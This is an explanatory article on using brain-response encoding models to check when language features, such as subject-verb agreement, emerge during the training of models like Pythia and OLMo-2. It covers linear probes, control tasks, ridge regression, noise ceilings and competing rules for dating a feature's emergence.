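# Using brain-response prediction to check when language features emerge in language model training

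## Probes, brain encoding models and the proposed check

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word or piece of a word comes next in a text. Developers start with random numbers in the network and adjust them over billions or trillions of words to improve the estimates. Nobody writes grammar rules or word definitions into the network, yet a finished model can handle both, so it must have learned them during training. One branch of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks) tries to find out when. Researchers take copies of a model from different points in its training and test each copy for some feature of language, such as the difference between singular and plural nouns. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to read the feature from the network's internal state.

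The point in training at which a probe detects a feature depends partly on how researchers train the probe. Brain recordings may provide a second check. The model's internal states, which the probe takes as input, also partly predict brain responses in people who hear or read the same text. If those responses depend on a feature, the predictions should improve at about the time the model acquires it.

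### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the length of the list is the layer's width. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 therefore produces 32 lists of 4,096 numbers for each token. Researchers also call these lists hidden states, representations or embeddings.

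Activations depend on the text and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, identified by the number of tokens the model has been trained on so far. If researchers run the same sentence through the checkpoints at one billion and one hundred billion tokens, any difference in the activations must come from the training in between.

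Most developers publish only the final weights, or none at all, so studies of when features emerge during training rely heavily on a few open model families. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters for this kind of study. All 16 were trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, and each has 154 checkpoints. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens. The team saved every model before the first step, then at ten doubling steps from 1 to 512 (about 1.07 billion tokens), and then at every thousandth step (about every 2.1 billion tokens).

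The second relevant model family is OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 4.05 trillion tokens, more than thirteen times Pythia's total, and published the training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints across the family. OLMo-2 is a better model than Pythia, and its checkpoints cover a much longer training run. But the public checkpoints miss the earliest part of training. The first one that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) could obtain for *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* had already been trained on a billion tokens.

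That gap can hide the event a researcher wants to date. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked the probabilities that Pythia models give to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The preference for the correct form started to grow by about 100 million tokens, but the models' internal vectors for the same words began to move towards their final directions only well after one billion. The team could not locate when the preference started to grow in OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, because the developers had released no checkpoints from that early in training.

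Tokens are a better measure of training progress than hours or training steps, which vary with hardware and batch size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also reports that Pythia models of different sizes tend to develop the same abilities at about the same token count, which gives some empirical support for using tokens.

An emergence date is the token count at which a stated measure of a feature first meets a stated criterion. Both the measure and the criterion are choices. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the first checkpoint at which accuracy on a task passes a threshold, which can be absolute (such as 80% correct) or relative (a fraction of the model's own best result). If a model's accuracy climbs to 60% and stays there, the skill never emerges under the 80% absolute threshold, but it emerges at 54% accuracy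 under a relative threshold of 90%.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the instrument in its standard form, for networks that classify images. Let h be the list of activations at one layer for one input. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, b is a list of offsets, and softmax is a function that turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. For the singular–plural probe there are two labels, hence two rows. The researcher collects activations for many nouns whose number is known, adjusts W and b until the probabilities match the labels, and then measures accuracy on nouns that the probe has not met. The network itself stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading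 at many places without changing what they measure.

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations. Researchers impose this limit because a larger classifier might work out the property itself from simpler information in the activations, and then its success would reveal little about the network. When a linear probe succeeds, the feature lies along some direction in the space of activations. For example, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds a single direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In the stronger models, this direction also carries over to other constructions and languages.

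*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe more generally as any function from a layer's activations to a property of the input. Under this definition, the score depends on the probe, the examples used to train and test it, the network, and the network's training data. To date when a feature emerges, researchers need to isolate changes in the network, so they keep the probe's design and examples the same at every checkpoint. Many also add a control task, in which the probe is trained on arbitrary labels, to see how much it can learn on its own.

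A probe can extract information even from an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers of random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Probe accuracy over training therefore has no natural zero, and whether a feature is readable is always a matter of degree.

### What the brain recordings contain

Three methods supply most of the brain data in this field. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue typically 2 or 3 millimetres across, but it blurs events over several seconds, as Toneva and Wehbe (2019) point out in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the skull to measure magnetic fields up to a thousand times a second,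 but it can locate their source only to within centimetres. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons have put directly on the surface of a patient's brain. It is fast and fairly precise in location, but it has few participants and the electrodes cover only parts of the brain.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) used fMRI from two people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, and ECoG from nine people who had heard one 30-minute podcast. It kept the high-gamma band of the ECoG signal (70 to 200 cycles per second).

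The language network is a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, mainly on the left, that respond to language and only weakly to other things. Neuroscientists find it separately in each person with a localizer, a short scan that compares responses to sentences with responses to a matched control such as lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) review the evidence for its selectivity in *From Language to Cognition*. Music and arithmetic hardly engage the network, and people whose brain damage is confined to it lose language but can keep their arithmetic and general reasoning.

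Those patients are one reason to separate two kinds of linguistic ability. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. A standard test gives the model a pair of sentences, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the first. Functional competence is the use of language in the world, which draws on knowledge and reasoning. A test might ask which state of matter has neither a definite volume nor a definite shape. The language network is the obvious place to look for an effect of a formal competence feature, but it may be the wrong place to look for an effect of world knowledge.

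### From activations to a brain score

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain responses to language from a language model's activations on the same input. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) uses a typical method, which Cheng and colleagues adopted for their own fMRI work.

Three people listened to roughly 95 stories while a scanner recorded activity across the whole brain every two seconds, producing about 33,000 measurements per voxel. The researchers fed transcripts of the same stories to a language model and stored the activations at one layer for every word. The model had at least 256 tokens of preceding text as context wherever the story was long enough. Because people speak several words in two seconds, the researchers then smoothed and resampled the activations to match the scanner's timing.

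fMRI measures blood oxygen, which peaks seconds after the neural activity that causes it, so each scan mostly reflects words from a few seconds earlier. Antonello and colleagues account for this delay by giving the regression four copies of the activations, from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds before the scan. The regression weights each copy separately, so the shape of the delayed response can differ from voxel to voxel (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier instead blur the activations with one standard response curve, which adds no predictors but assumes that blood flow responds the same way throughout the brain.

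The regression itself comes third. Call the table of delayed activations X, with one row per scan and one column per predictor, and let y be the measured responses of one voxel. The aim is a list of weights w such that Xw comes close to y. A layer of width 4,096 with four delays has 16,384 predictors, against some 33,000 noisy measurements, and ordinary least squares would use that freedom to fit the noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises

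‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ too low the model overfits, and with λ too high it underfits, so researchers try a range of values on parts of the fitting data and keep the best. The penalty does not cure everything. In the widest models that Antonello and colleagues tried, the delayed predictors outnumbered the scans, and they suspect that this is why brain prediction stopped improving with size at around 30 billion parameters.

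The encoding model has separate weights for each voxel, and a brain has on the order of 100,000 voxels. Once fitted, the model predicts responses to text not used in fitting, and the researcher computes the correlation r between predicted and measured responses for each voxel. This held-out text may be whole stories or scattered moments from the same stories used in fitting. Scattered moments are a much easier test because they resemble the neighbouring moments the model was fitted on. The brain score is this held-out performance, given as a correlation or as the share of variance explained, and usually averaged over a region or all of cortex.

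The last step allows for noise. A person who hears the same story twice does not produce the same recording twice, so no model could reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Antonello and colleagues played one test story ten times and computed

r_max = 1 / √(1 + NP / (N × SP))

where N is the number of repeats averaged together, SP is the variance that recurs at every hearing and NP is the variance that does not. Dividing r by r_max gives a normalised score. AlKhamissi and colleagues get their ceiling in another way, by predicting one person's responses from those of the other participants. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier do not divide by a ceiling in their main score, and instead keep only the quarter of voxels in which participants' responses agree best.

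A single voxel's noise ceiling does not depend on the language model, so dividing by it scales the voxel's scores at all checkpoints by the same factor and does not change the point in training at which they rise. Dividing can shift that point when scores are averaged over many voxels or several data sets, because it gives noisy recordings more weight.

### A worked example with invented numbers

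Suppose a layer has only two activations, there is no delay to account for, and one voxel gave the responses below. The researcher fits on moments 1 to 4 and tests on moments 5 to 8. All the numbers are made up.

| Moment | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Measured response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | (fitting) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | (fitting) |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (fitting) |
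| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | (fitting) |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1.6 |
| 8 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2.4 |

For the four fitting moments, XᵀX is 4 times the identity matrix and Xᵀy is (8, 2). Without a penalty, the weights would be (8/4, 2/4), or (2, 0.5). With λ = 1, they shrink to (8/5, 2/5), or (1.6, 0.4). The prediction for moment 8 is then 1.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−2) = −2.4. The encoding model predicts moments 5 and 8 well but gets the wrong sign on 6 and 7, and the correlation over these four moments is 0.40.

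Suppose the researcher played the test passage ten times, and in a single hearing the noise had ten times the variance of the signal. Averaging the ten responses makes the two variances equal, so r_max is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Dividing 0.40 by r_max gives a normalised score of about 0.57.

The same four rows can train a probe. Suppose moments 1 and 2 fall on plural nouns, labeled +1, and moments 3 and 4 fall on singular nouns, labeled −1. Replacing y with these labels in the ridge formula gives the weights (0.8, 0), so the probe uses only activation 1 to distinguish plural from singular. The voxel's encoding model also weights activation 1 four times as heavily as activation 2. This doesn't show that the voxel responds to plurality, because if the plural nouns in this story also happened to be the longer words, a voxel that responds to word length could have produced exactly the same weights.

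### Two linear readouts of the same activations

What works in the toy case holds generally. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, Pythia and OLMo-2 among them, for a word's dictionary form and its inflection. Their linear probe is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

which is the encoding formula with a table of word labels, Y, where the voxel's responses stood. An encoding model has one column of weights per voxel, and this probe has one per label. Cheng and colleagues, who run both kinds of regression on the layers of the same models, describe the early encoding models outright as linear probes.

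Probes and encoding models have very different targets, however. A probe predicts a category defined by linguists, with one clean value per word, while an encoding model predicts a voxel's response, which is a noisy mixture of everything the tissue reacts to, blurred over several words. They therefore need different corrections. The control task accounts for what the probe learns by itself, and the noise ceiling accounts for the part of the response that no model could predict.

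Brain responses give the check an independent target, but predicting them relies on the same method as a probe. Both are regressions that detect only what a weighted sum of the network's activations can extract. If a network encodes a feature non-linearly for a long stretch of training and then starts to encode it linearly, probe accuracy and brain score might both jump at that moment, even though the information was already there.

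Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described in 2008, avoids fitting weights altogether. It takes a set of stimuli, for example 100 sentences, and computes for every pair how far apart the two sentences are inside the model and how far apart they are in the brain. With h_i for the model's activations to sentence i, v_i for the pattern of voxel responses, and corr for correlation, one common version is

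D_model(i, j) = 1 − corr(h_i, h_j)

D_brain(i, j) = 1 − corr(v_i, v_j)

RSA = corr(D_model, D_brain), taken over all pairs with i < j

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares sentences in pairs, and a hundred sentences make 4,950 of them. The score is high when sentences that are close together in the model are also close together in the brain. Belinkov classes RSA and related methods as probes without parameters, since they have nothing to train that could memorise the examples.

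The drawback of RSA is that it cannot give a feature more or less weight. In the invented example, both activations contribute equally to the distances between moments, while the regression could give one four times the weight of the other. In a layer of width 4,096, a newly learned feature that occupies one direction with little variance will barely change the distances. A regression could give that direction a large weight, so its score could rise at a checkpoint where the RSA score stays flat.

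### The proposed check

Researchers in both fields have called for a reference outside the model. In 2019, Toneva and Wehbe proposed using brain recordings to interpret language models, arguing that the brain is the only system known to understand language. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, argue that interpretability lacks external validation, because a probe may show that syntactic information can be recovered from a network but not whether the network organises it as a real language system does. They consider ordinary brain prediction too correlational to settle this. They instead damage layers of a model and compare the resulting errors with those of stroke patients, whose lesions show which brain tissue a function needs.

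Applied to emergence dates, the idea takes the form of an argument in four steps.

1. A probe can read feature F from the model's activations from token count t onwards, and could not do so before.
2. Responses to language in some part of the brain depend on F.
3. So an encoding model built on the activations should predict that part of the brain better from about t onwards.
4. If the brain score rises at t, this supports the probe's date. If it does not rise, this counts against the date.

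The two outcomes in step 4 do different logical work. A missing rise shows that something went wrong upstream without showing where. Perhaps the probe's date is wrong, perhaps the brain's response does not depend on F after all, or the recordings may be too noisy to register the change. A rise that does occur is worth as much as it would be surprising otherwise. In terms of odds,

odds after the rise = odds before × P(rise at t, if the date is right) / P(rise at t, if the date is wrong)

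If a rise at t has an 80% probability when the date is right and a 60% probability when it is wrong (again, invented figures), observing the rise shifts even odds to only 4 to 3 in favor of the date. This result depends heavily on the second probability, which depends on how many other things improve in a model around the same token count.

Probing research on control tasks, simple versus complex probes, criteria for emergence and checkpoint spacing is relevant to the first step. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 32 and 64, or about 67 and 134 million tokens, so a probe can only place an onset at 100 million tokens somewhere between the two. Behavioural tests, such as the sentence pairs for formal competence, are also relevant because they can show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Belinkov stresses that probing alone cannot show this.

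The second step is a claim about people, and much of the evidence for it comes from experiments that involve no language model, such as localizer scans, studies of brain damage, and comparisons of sentences that differ in a single respect. Toneva and Wehbe warn against reverse inference, in which a researcher concludes that a process is occurring because a region that an earlier study linked to it is active. They allow an interpretation only if the region's function is well established for a similar task, or if the same experiment shows that the network's activations and the process explain an overlapping part of the response. Their proof of concept meets the second condition. In MEG recordings, a word's part of speech and its activations in ELMo, an early language model, predicted a shared portion of the signal over the left front of the head about 200 milliseconds after the word appeared.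 Experiments that delete F from the activations and measure how far the brain score falls also provide evidence about this step.

Step 3 uses curves of brain scores over training. AlKhamissi and colleagues computed them at 34 checkpoints for eight sizes of Pythia, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2. The inference holds only if F accounts for enough of the response to raise the score above the noise and adds something the activations did not already predict. If the activations already predicted the response through word length or word frequency, and F correlates with these in the test stories, the score may hardly change when F emerges. Analyses that break a brain score into components, and comparisons with simple baselines, can help show whether F adds something new.

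The relevant evidence for the inference in step 4 is comparative. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) recommends that researchers separately report results including plain held-out prediction, the gain over nuisance baselines, the advantage over matched controls, and tests for whether a particular computation is responsible. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model that is useful as a predictor from one that passes stricter tests, such as reproducing the pattern of agreement between one brain and another. A feature F dated to t allows a simple comparison of this kind. If the brain score rises at t by as much in a region with no plausible use for F, such as the primary visual cortex of people who are only listening, as it does in the language network, the rise is poor evidence that the model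 gained F at t.

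## Dating a feature from inside the model

The argument for a brain check starts with an estimate of when a feature emerges in training, based on the language model alone. Researchers have made such estimates since at least 2019, when Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez found that an LSTM, an older type of language network, encodes syntactic information early in training. Later studies date many more features, and the dates depend heavily on the criterion for counting a feature as learned.

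### Early dates from masked models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, a masked language model with 125 million parameters. A masked model learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. The team saved about 62 checkpoints over a million training updates and ran five sets of tests on each. In one set, linear probes labelled words with their part of speech and grammatical relations. The other four sets needed no probe and included tests of whether the model scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher and whether it could fill in a missing fact.

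For each test, the team recorded how many updates the model needed to reach 90%, 95% and 97% of its own best score. The linear probes passed 97% after 20% of training, or about 25 billion tokens. The grammatical sentence pairs took 36% of training, and most tests of facts and common sense took more than half. The model showed no learning on many of the reasoning tests. This order held when they trained new copies on Wikipedia, news or stories alone.

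Dating a skill by a percentage of its best score only makes sense if the score rises during training. On one reasoning test, about whether something is always, sometimes or never true, RoBERTa did best before any training, so the rule dates the skill to step zero. The results also depend on the choice of test. Chiang, Huang and Lee concluded in 2020 that factual knowledge does not generally improve during training. Liu and colleagues found that it does, and they attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's narrower set of factual questions, on which scores level off quickly.

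Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found more abrupt changes in masked models. They tracked whether the model's attention (the mechanism that lets one word draw on another) linked grammatically related words, and whether the model could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Syntax had two onsets in these models. The attention pattern appeared first, in a sudden spike, and then levelled off. The model's prediction error kept falling steeply, and grammatical ability followed in a second transition. Both transitions remained when the team used continuous measures, which addresses critics' argument that sudden jumps in "emergent" abilities can be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

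### What the probe learns by itself

A high probe score can come from the probe. A probe for parts of speech trains on thousands of labelled words, and it could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, whatever the network makes of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the recipe in two steps. The researcher first gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, say "adverb" for "walk", and then relabels the whole corpus to match, so that "walk" counts as an adverb wherever it occurs. A second probe trains on these labels, and the difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

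selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. If selectivity is low, the probe may have relied on something else.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes are more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy on parts of speech. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio did. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that multi-layer probes scored well even on a RoBERTa with random weights, in some cases close to their highest score. When a probe's score starts near its maximum, its curve over training can't show when the feature emerged.

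Control tasks may overstate how much a probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a short trained prompt to make the language model itself produce the label. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests in the paper indicated that this probe learns very little by itself. *Probing via Prompting* suggests that activations may carry the random labels too, because each word has one fixed random label and any activation that identifies the word also determines the label.

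When dating a feature, the size of the control score matters less than whether it changes during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained real and control probes for 12 features, ranging from word frequency to part of speech and named-entity type, at 19 checkpoints of the 410-million- and one-billion-parameter Pythia models. The control scores hardly changed, so for many features selectivity followed nearly the same curve as the raw score, shifted up or down. For two features, the length of a word's grammatical link and its depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity stayed negative throughout because a word's identity is easier to read than its place in a tree. Selectivity for these two features still rose steadily, so the team could date the increase.

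The amount of probe data also affects the date. When Wang and colleagues fitted their part-of-speech probes on half the sentences, the date in Pythia-410M moved from about step 490 to about step 380.

### One accuracy curve, three dates

Suppose a probe chooses between two equally common labels for 1,000 test words, and the researcher has a checkpoint from each time the training data doubled. The accuracies in this example are invented.

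| Tokens (billions) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 54 | 55 | 66 | 68 | 69 | 76 | 84 | 90 |

A feature can be dated to the point where accuracy first rises above chance. Guessing on 1,000 test words gives 50% accuracy on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. If the researcher requires accuracy two standard errors above chance, the threshold is 53.2%, and the feature emerges at 0.25 billion tokens. With only 100 test words, the threshold would be 60%, and the feature would be dated to 1 billion tokens.

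A feature can be dated to the first checkpoint where accuracy has made more than half of its final gain. Here accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, so the halfway mark is 70%, and the first checkpoint above it is at 8 billion tokens. This date depends on where training ends. If the run had stopped at 4 billion tokens, when accuracy was 69%, the halfway mark would have been 59.5% and the date 1 billion tokens.

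The **steepest-rise** rule dates a feature to the interval with the largest gain per doubling of training tokens, here the 11 points between 0.5 and 1 billion. Wang and colleagues use this rule and put the date at the geometric mean of the two checkpoints, here √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71 billion tokens. The result depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If gains are measured per token instead of per doubling, the steepest rise is the 4 points between 0.125 and 0.25 billion.

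The same curve thus gives dates of 0.25, 8 and 0.71 billion tokens, the latest 32 times the earliest. Subtracting a control score would not make these dates agree. If the control probe scored 56% at every checkpoint, the half-gain and steepest-rise dates would not change. Only the onset would move, to 1 billion tokens, where the real probe first scores above the control.

Averaging over layers also complicates dating a feature. In Pythia-1B, the readability of word frequency rises most steeply between steps 32 and 64 in five layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. Wang and colleagues' average for the whole model falls between these two periods, when few layers show their steepest rise.

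### From readable to used

A model may carry information that it never uses. Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2021, called amnesic probing. The researcher trains a linear probe, takes the direction w that it reads (scaled to length one), and removes that direction from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

In the two-activation example, where the probe for plural nouns relied only on activation 1, the removal sets activation 1 to zero and leaves activation 2 unchanged. The model then continues from h′. If its predictions get worse, it was using something along w. This doesn't prove that the labelled feature was responsible, because the removal also takes away anything else that lies along w. To find when the model starts using a feature, a researcher has to repeat the removal at every checkpoint.

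Subject–verb agreement in Pythia is the best-documented case of a feature becoming readable from a model before it shapes the model's choices. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict, from the text before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe's selectivity rose most steeply at about step 297, or about 0.6 billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step. The model's preference for the correct verb, which they measured on standard sentence pairs, rose most steeply at about step 1,414, or about 3 billion tokens.

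Part of that early signal may come from a shortcut. Every sentence in the probe's data had between one and four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between subject and verb, so the last word before the verb is informative. A guess based on that word alone is right 84.7% of the time, and the probe had risen to 93% after about 1,000 steps. If the rule for emergence required the probe to beat the last-word guess, the feature would probably count as readable later, closer to when the model starts using it.

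In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) dated the use of subject-verb agreement more directly. They tested Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are", counting a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. Up to step 512, every model scored below 2% because it favored the singular verb regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, the median score for the ten smaller models was 96.9%.

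The team then looked for the circuit, the set of components inside the model that does the work. Let G be the model's average preference for the first sentence's verb ("is") over the second's ("are"), as a difference in log probability. A model that has learned agreement has a positive G when it reads the first sentence and a negative G when it reads the second. To test whether a set of components is necessary, the researchers replace its activations with their averages, and see how much of G disappears. To test whether it is sufficient, they replace its activations with those from the other sentence of the pair, and see how far the preference swings towards the other verb:

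necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G for the other sentence)

In the finished Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 for the first sentence and −3.48 for the second. Averaging a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that carries information from one word's position to another's) lowers G to 0.76, and swapping it lowers G to −2.29. The circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%, and its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83%.

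The model first learned agreement with a different circuit, in which two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb. By step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important, although accuracy had hardly changed. The number of neurons needed at the subject also tended to fall over training, but unevenly. In Pythia-1B it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models it jumped back up after spikes in the training error.

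Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed individual features instead of components. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Their crosscoder does this for several checkpoints at once with one shared dictionary, here of 16,384 features, so that feature number 7,489 can be compared across checkpoints. (Other researchers use such sparse features to predict brain responses.) For each feature i, Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effect of switching it off on the model's preference for the correct verb, and divided that effect among the checkpoints:

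share of feature i at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| over all checkpoints

In Pythia-1B, a feature that detects the word "woman" has importance shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The shares are 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 for a feature that detects plural nouns denoting people, and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 for one that detects prepositions. Accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. After that, features tied to particular words kept losing importance, while more general grammatical features gained it. The team found similar shifts after accuracy levelled off in OLMo-1B, which it followed up to 3 trillion tokens, and in the multilingual BLOOM-1B.

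Crosscoder dates are coarse, because a feature first found to matter at the 286-billion-token checkpoint could have become important at any point after the 4-billion-token one. The dates also depend partly on the model's behaviour, since the team chose checkpoints where accuracy and activations changed most. The team estimated each feature's effect from gradients, an approximation that does not guarantee the feature has a causal role.

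Converted to tokens, the dates for agreement in Pythia look like this.

| Event | Model | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe selectivity rises fastest (Wang and colleagues) | 410M | 0.6 |
| Preference for the correct verb rises fastest (Wang and colleagues) | 410M | 3.0 |
| Accuracy on both sentences goes from under 2% to about 97% (Yao and colleagues) | 410M, ten runs | between 1.1 and 4.2 |
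| The final attention head becomes the most important (Yao and colleagues) | 1B | by 38 |
| Late grammatical features become important (Bayazit and colleagues) | 1B | between 4 and 286 |

The two dates for behaviour are close, considering that the teams used different sentences and scoring. Agreement was readable inside the model about five times earlier, and the parts of the model that handle it kept changing for at least ten times longer, so there are at least three defensible dates for when Pythia learned agreement.

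### Dates from the geometry of activations

Wang and colleagues also looked for the point at which training itself starts to bear on a feature. During training, the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the activations shows which directions affect the error most. The team measured the share π of the squared gradient that lies in the k directions a probe reads, out of d in the layer, and compared it with the share a random set of k directions would capture on average:

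engagement = log₂( π / (k/d) )

The part-of-speech probe reads 15 of the 1,024 directions in Pythia-410M, so by chance those directions would capture about 1.5% of the gradient. If they capture 2.9%, about twice that share, engagement is 1. Concept Energy is the probe's engagement minus that of the control probe.

Concept Energy's first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 features in Pythia-410M and for 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. For agreement in Pythia-410M, the two events roughly coincided, at steps 357 and 297, a gap of less than half the usual distance between checkpoints. However, the overall order is fragile. When Wang and colleagues instead dated Concept Energy by the point at which half of its total had accumulated, it came first for only 4 of the 12 features in each model. Close to half of the layer curves also had more than one peak. Wang and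 colleagues warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that the model uses a feature.

Intrinsic dimension, another geometric measure, is the number of independent directions in which activations vary, and estimating it requires no probe. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated it for each short text from the 1,000 nearest texts in a reference set. They then predicted it from 46 properties of the text, such as length, share of nouns and number of explicit subjects. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, these properties explained 20% of the variance in intrinsic dimension at step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) and 48% at step 8,000 (17 billion), and the figure stayed near 50% after that.

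This jump does not clearly mark the arrival of grammar, because at step 8,000 the most useful predictor by far was the number of sentences in the text. Pronouns, nouns and verbs became prominent only at the next checkpoint, at 44 billion tokens. The middle layer of Apertus-8B was already at 45% at its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. Domenichelli and colleagues conclude that the two series cannot establish a shared point of emergence. Their measure describes how activations are arranged, so it cannot show when a single feature becomes readable or when the model starts to use it.

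### Predicting activations from linguistic features

A probe that reads parts of speech may really be reading word identity, since many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with such correlations by reversing the regression. Their "encoding probe" predicts a model's activations from linguistic features, much as neuroscientists predict brain responses. If U is the share of the activations' variance that the regression leaves unexplained on held-out data, then

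contribution of F = U(all features except F) − U(all features)

The contribution counts only what F explains over and above the other features, and it puts all features on the same scale.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a masked text model, and to several versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. In BERT, information about individual words contributed more than syntax, but removing syntax still left more variance unexplained, so the word information the team supplied does not fully account for the model's syntactic information. The speech results show that a probe's accuracy on a feature can be a poor measure of how much that feature contributes to the activations. Ordinary probes on the basic wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet speech sounds contributed more than the speaker did. In a version the team had retrained to recognise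 speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers, where they contributed almost nothing.

The study used finished models, so it reports no emergence dates. Applying its method to a series of checkpoints could show when a feature begins to account for a share of the activations that nothing else explains. This would not show whether the model uses the feature, because the method measures only association. Features described by many numbers also have an advantage over those described by few.

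A feature that accounts for very little of the activations' variance needs a large weight to affect the predicted brain response, and the ridge penalty discourages large weights. A probe may therefore read the feature easily even though the feature has little effect on the brain score.

### What an outside measure would have to add

Wang and colleagues point out that studies of this kind assume changes in probe performance reflect what the model is learning, and that nobody has validated this assumption independently. The other internal methods offer only limited help because they aren't fully independent of the probe or of one another. Concept Energy takes its directions from the probe, while circuits and crosscoder features both depend on the sentence pairs researchers use to test behaviour. The main thing brain recordings could contribute is evidence that doesn't depend on the probe's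 labels or those sentence pairs.

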